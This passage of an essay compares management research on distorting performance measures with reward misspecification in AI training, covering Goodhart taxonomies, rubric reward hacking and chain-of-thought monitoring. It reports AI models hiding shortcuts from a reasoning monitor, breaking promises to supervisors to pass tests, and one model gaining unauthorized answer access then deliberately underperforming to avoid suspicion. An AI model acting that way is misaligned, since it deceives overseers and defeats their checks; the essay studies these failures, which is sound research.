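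Other research suggests that the stated purpose matters somewhat. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* describes experiments by David Welsh of Arizona State University and his colleagues, in which 61% of people who thought they had an outcome goal inflated their results, against 44% of those who thought they had a learning goal. A learning goal is not quite the same as a figure kept for information, but the result suggests that changing the purpose can reduce false reporting while leaving much of it in place. The article also reports that Michael Harris and a colleague concluded that some people will treat a metric as the goal simply because it exists, even with no pay attached, which is very close to Ridgway's remark.

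Austin makes two exceptions to his pessimism, one for organizations whose culture makes it unthinkable to use measurements against individuals and one for work that managers can measure completely. The critical dimensions of a job are the kinds of effort on which its value depends. Austin calls it full supervision when managers measure all of them and partial supervision when they miss at least one. He expects partial supervision to cause harm, as in Blau's employment office. Full supervision prevents this harm but may be too expensive, and managers often wrongly believe they have achieved it. The factory example adds a condition, because head office measured both critical dimensions there and still did harm. It judged the manager on a badly designed sum of the two instead of asking for a set amount of each.

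### The balanced scorecard

The best-known modern case for multiple measures is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. They wanted senior managers to look at a small set of measures covering four areas: finance, customers, internal processes, and innovation and learning. Seeing these together, managers could notice when an improvement in one area had made another worse. This partly answers Ridgway, who worried about a subordinate guessing at trade-offs alone. With a scorecard, her superiors can at least see the loss and discuss it with her. A short list should also avoid the overload that the Italian directors described.

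Kaplan and Norton compared the scorecard to the instruments in an aircraft cockpit, since a pilot needs to know fuel, speed, altitude and direction all at once. Austin replied that an organization is made up of people who know that someone is reading the dials. He wrote that the comparison would be accurate only if gremlins worked the wing flaps and the fuel supply, controlled what the instruments showed, and feared that the pilot might replace them. His objection applies however many dials there are. It is strongest where the people being measured also produce the figures, and weaker where customers or outside inspectors produce them.

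A scorecard also leaves the weight of each measure unstated, so two managers can read the same scorecard and reach different decisions. If a company ties bonuses to the scorecard, someone has to decide how much each measure counts, and the scorecard becomes a composite score, with the same problems as any other.

The evidence that scorecards improve results is thin. Government Executive reports that Harris and his colleague recommend using several yardsticks, and describes this as the logic behind the scorecard, because people are less likely to confuse a strategy with a number when there are several numbers. That is plausible, but the article names no organization that did better after adopting a scorecard. Its examples of failure concern single targets, so they cannot show how several would have worked. The English ambulance ratings, which combined several targets, are less encouraging,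 since the trusts improved most on the standards that carried the most weight.

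## How far the argument carries over to rewards in AI

AI researchers who write about bad measures usually start from Goodhart's law. They call the measure a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a proxy can break its connection with the goal:

- **Regressional:** choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for luck and error in the score.
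- **Extremal:** pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that changes or bypasses the link between proxy and goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone else, with different goals, acts in a way that breaks the link.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional problem with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. In the simplest model, a candidate's score is ability plus random error. If the two vary equally, a candidate who scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in ability, even if nobody cheats.

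Almost all of Ridgway's cases are adversarial, though the word is too harsh for them. Manheim and Garrabrant use "Cobra effect" for cases where the person in charge creates the incentive, after a perhaps untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The interviewers who hurried, the investigators who picked easy cases and the factory managers who skipped maintenance are all examples. Some of these cases are also extremal, a term that describes how the link between measure and goal breaks, while "adversarial" describes who breaks it. A factory that skips repairs to set a monthly record is no longer working under the conditions in which high output was a sign of good management.

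Two of Ridgway's cases, the arguments over standard costs and the ill feeling between Air Force crews, fit none of the four. Both harm an organization even if its figures track its goals perfectly.

Ridgway had little to say about failures in which nobody reacts to the measure, though these matter a great deal in AI. If a manager promotes the investigator with the best month, the choice will partly reflect luck. If employment offices that hold more interviews place more people only because their local economy is good, ordering more interviews won't increase placements, however conscientious the interviewers are.

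Ridgway's argument can be compared with ideas in AI safety, but no work in that field appears to build on his article. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas but not him.

### How a reward steers training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Reward misspecification means training an AI system on a reward that differs from what its designers want.

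*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a misspecified reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how likely the answer is to be acceptable, s is some irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, is how closely the reward follows q. Suppose that α is 0.6 and s is length. A short answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 earns 0.58. A long one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 earns 0.72, so training makes the worse answer more common.

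In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues class a similar example as causal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect to see the adversarial kind in their experiments because they thought the models of the time were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy.

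Blau's interviewers hurried because they understood what their managers were counting. A model can end up hurrying without understanding anything about its grader, because training selects for hurried attempts if they score better.

### A single reward

The nearest equivalent of Ridgway's single measure is a single reward signal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied reward signals in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they could write down both the true reward and a flawed proxy. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for commercial AI systems, but it shows that the fall is neither inevitable nor rare.

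Their explanation is geometric. A system's possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which the system can move. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, raising the proxy at first raises the true reward too. Once the system reaches a side of the solid, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

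In an invented example with the same structure, a system can put up to 10 units of effort into speed, x, and accuracy, y. The proxy is 3x + 2y and the true reward is x + 2y.

| Stage | Speed x | Accuracy y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All effort in use | 6 | 4 | 26 | 14 |
| End of training | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first the system raises the proxy by the steepest route, adding three units of speed for every two of accuracy, and the true reward rises too. Once it has used all 10 units, it can raise the proxy further only by trading accuracy for speed, which lowers the true reward. Pressure on an idle interviewer works in much the same way, first adding effort and only later redirecting it. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. Stopping early still yields less than the true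 reward of 20 that the system would get by putting all 10 units into accuracy.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that whether optimizing a proxy hurts the true goal depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. If enormous errors are more common than enormously good performance, an extremely high score is probably due to error. They distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

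In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the earlier assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of the goal. When goal and error both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, even though the correlation between them shrinks towards zero among the highest scores. They call this case benign. In another example, where extreme errors are common and large errors go together with poor performance, the goal falls towards zero as the proxy rises. For one choice of the error distribution, doubling an already high proxy score cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter.

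This is more precise than Ridgway's claim that a single measure may do harm. But Majka and El-Mhamdi don't account for anyone who deliberately manipulates the proxy, and they note that researchers still need to find out how common extreme errors are in practice.

### Groups of judges

Developers who distrust one reward model can use several, much as managers drew up lists of objectives. The comparison is loose. Training needs a single number to increase, so developers have to combine the scores, often by averaging them, whereas Ridgway's list was unweighted. The reward models also usually estimate the same thing, the quality of an answer, while Drucker's eight areas were different parts of a business.

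Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a proof that a group can reduce the damage from a faulty reward by bringing the average closer to the true one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examine what remains when the judges share some of their mistakes. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

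σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, because an answer that misleads every judge equally produces no disagreement, so someone has to compare the scores with an outside standard.

In an experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level mathematics problems, using models' judgements in place of an answer key. The reward rose more smoothly with a group of evaluators than when the model evaluated itself, but the group did not keep the reward in line with accuracy. In both cases, accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

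This failure would not have surprised Ridgway, but his objection about guessing the weights does not explain it, because the developers had already set the weights. Training produced answers that every evaluator rated highly.

### Weighted rubrics

Composite measures have a much closer equivalent in rubric rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward as the weighted sum of these marks, divided by the sum of the weights to keep it between 0 and 1. Apart from that division, this is the additive composite that Ridgway discussed.

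In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rubrics and had strong language models compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model when they rated five aspects of quality from 1 to 7 without it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that the trained model improved mainly in completeness and on criteria that check whether an answer contains something. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that if a rubric leaves out precision, relevance and concision, a model can cover the listed points while getting worse in those respects. Stronger checking of the criteria reduced the judges' preference for the original model but did not remove it.

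Training the model on a rubric is partial supervision in Austin's terms, because the rubric leaves out some of the qualities that make an answer good. The result is also better evidence against composite scores than Ridgway's Air Force case, where the trouble may have come mainly from resentment among colleagues who were ranked against each other, which could not have affected the model.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and requires the model to meet them together, much as the Tactical Air Command required a minimum of every kind of training. Neither remedy can add a criterion that nobody thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

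### Written reasoning and the grader

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning to learn how a model is working, so it is similar to a figure that managers collect only for information.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in the forum posts *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes what happened when training also put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, and looked for shortcuts, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. Over the course of the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting better. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent,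 and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning them in the other run because the grader could see its reasoning, although two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

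The result supports Austin's point that information deteriorates once someone uses it to reward or punish. It gives less support to Ridgway's remark that people treat even figures with no consequences as a guide to their job, because the model's openness hardly changed when the grader could not see the reasoning. Unlike a manager, who can only promise to ignore a figure, a developer can keep it out of the reward completely.

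That advantage is smaller if a model has learned to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, to change its beliefs about its grader. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two were swapped. The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

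| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late copy became honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. The documents about finishing the task did not make it less honest, since it had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents.

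Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law, while their choices between those other parties changed much less. The trend was weak or mixed on two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely. Although the researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety, they may have missed some other way in which the documents favoured one side.

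This result is the closest in AI to Ridgway's remark about measures defining the job. It also supersedes the reservation that Gao and colleagues made in 2022. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The interviewers who destroyed the records of failed interviews hid evidence in much the same way.

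### Where the comparison breaks down

An employee has aims of her own before anyone measures her. If a large bonus for interviews leads an interviewer who cares about her clients to rush them, she can go back to full service the day after her manager abolishes the bonus. A model's dispositions come partly from the reward itself, so a developer who withdraws a bad reward still has the model it produced and has to train it again. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a framework in which a well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of the model's other motivations. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, similarly writes about computations inside a model that gain or lose influence through selection.

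People change too, as Merton's officials did when they came to care more about the rules than about their purpose. But those officials started the job with other loyalties, which an employer can draw on. Holmström and Milgrom's case for a flat salary relies on such goodwill. It has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm cannot learn to favor one attempt over another if every attempt earns the same reward. Developers can stop training early or rely on what the model learned beforehand, but they cannot count on goodwill that training did not produce.

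Retraining is difficult because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts its grader's wishes can earn as much reward as one that shares its developers' aims. Training does not select between the two as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. An employer has a similar problem with an employee who behaves well only under supervision, but can learn about her from her colleagues and from her conduct in other jobs.

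Much of what Ridgway reported about the Air Force has no counterpart in these experiments. They did not examine low morale, role conflict or antagonism between crews, and none of these is needed to explain the results. Distorted communication does have a counterpart in the unreported shortcuts from Google's training run.

The interviewers also knew that their office existed to find people jobs. They could have told their managers that the count was causing harm, or ignored it at some disadvantage to themselves. The systems in Karwowski and colleagues' grids could do neither because they had no access to the true reward. Recent language models don't clearly resemble either the interviewers or the grid systems. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the late copy of o3 recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would fail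 it if the tests did not pass, promised not to use the tool, and used it.
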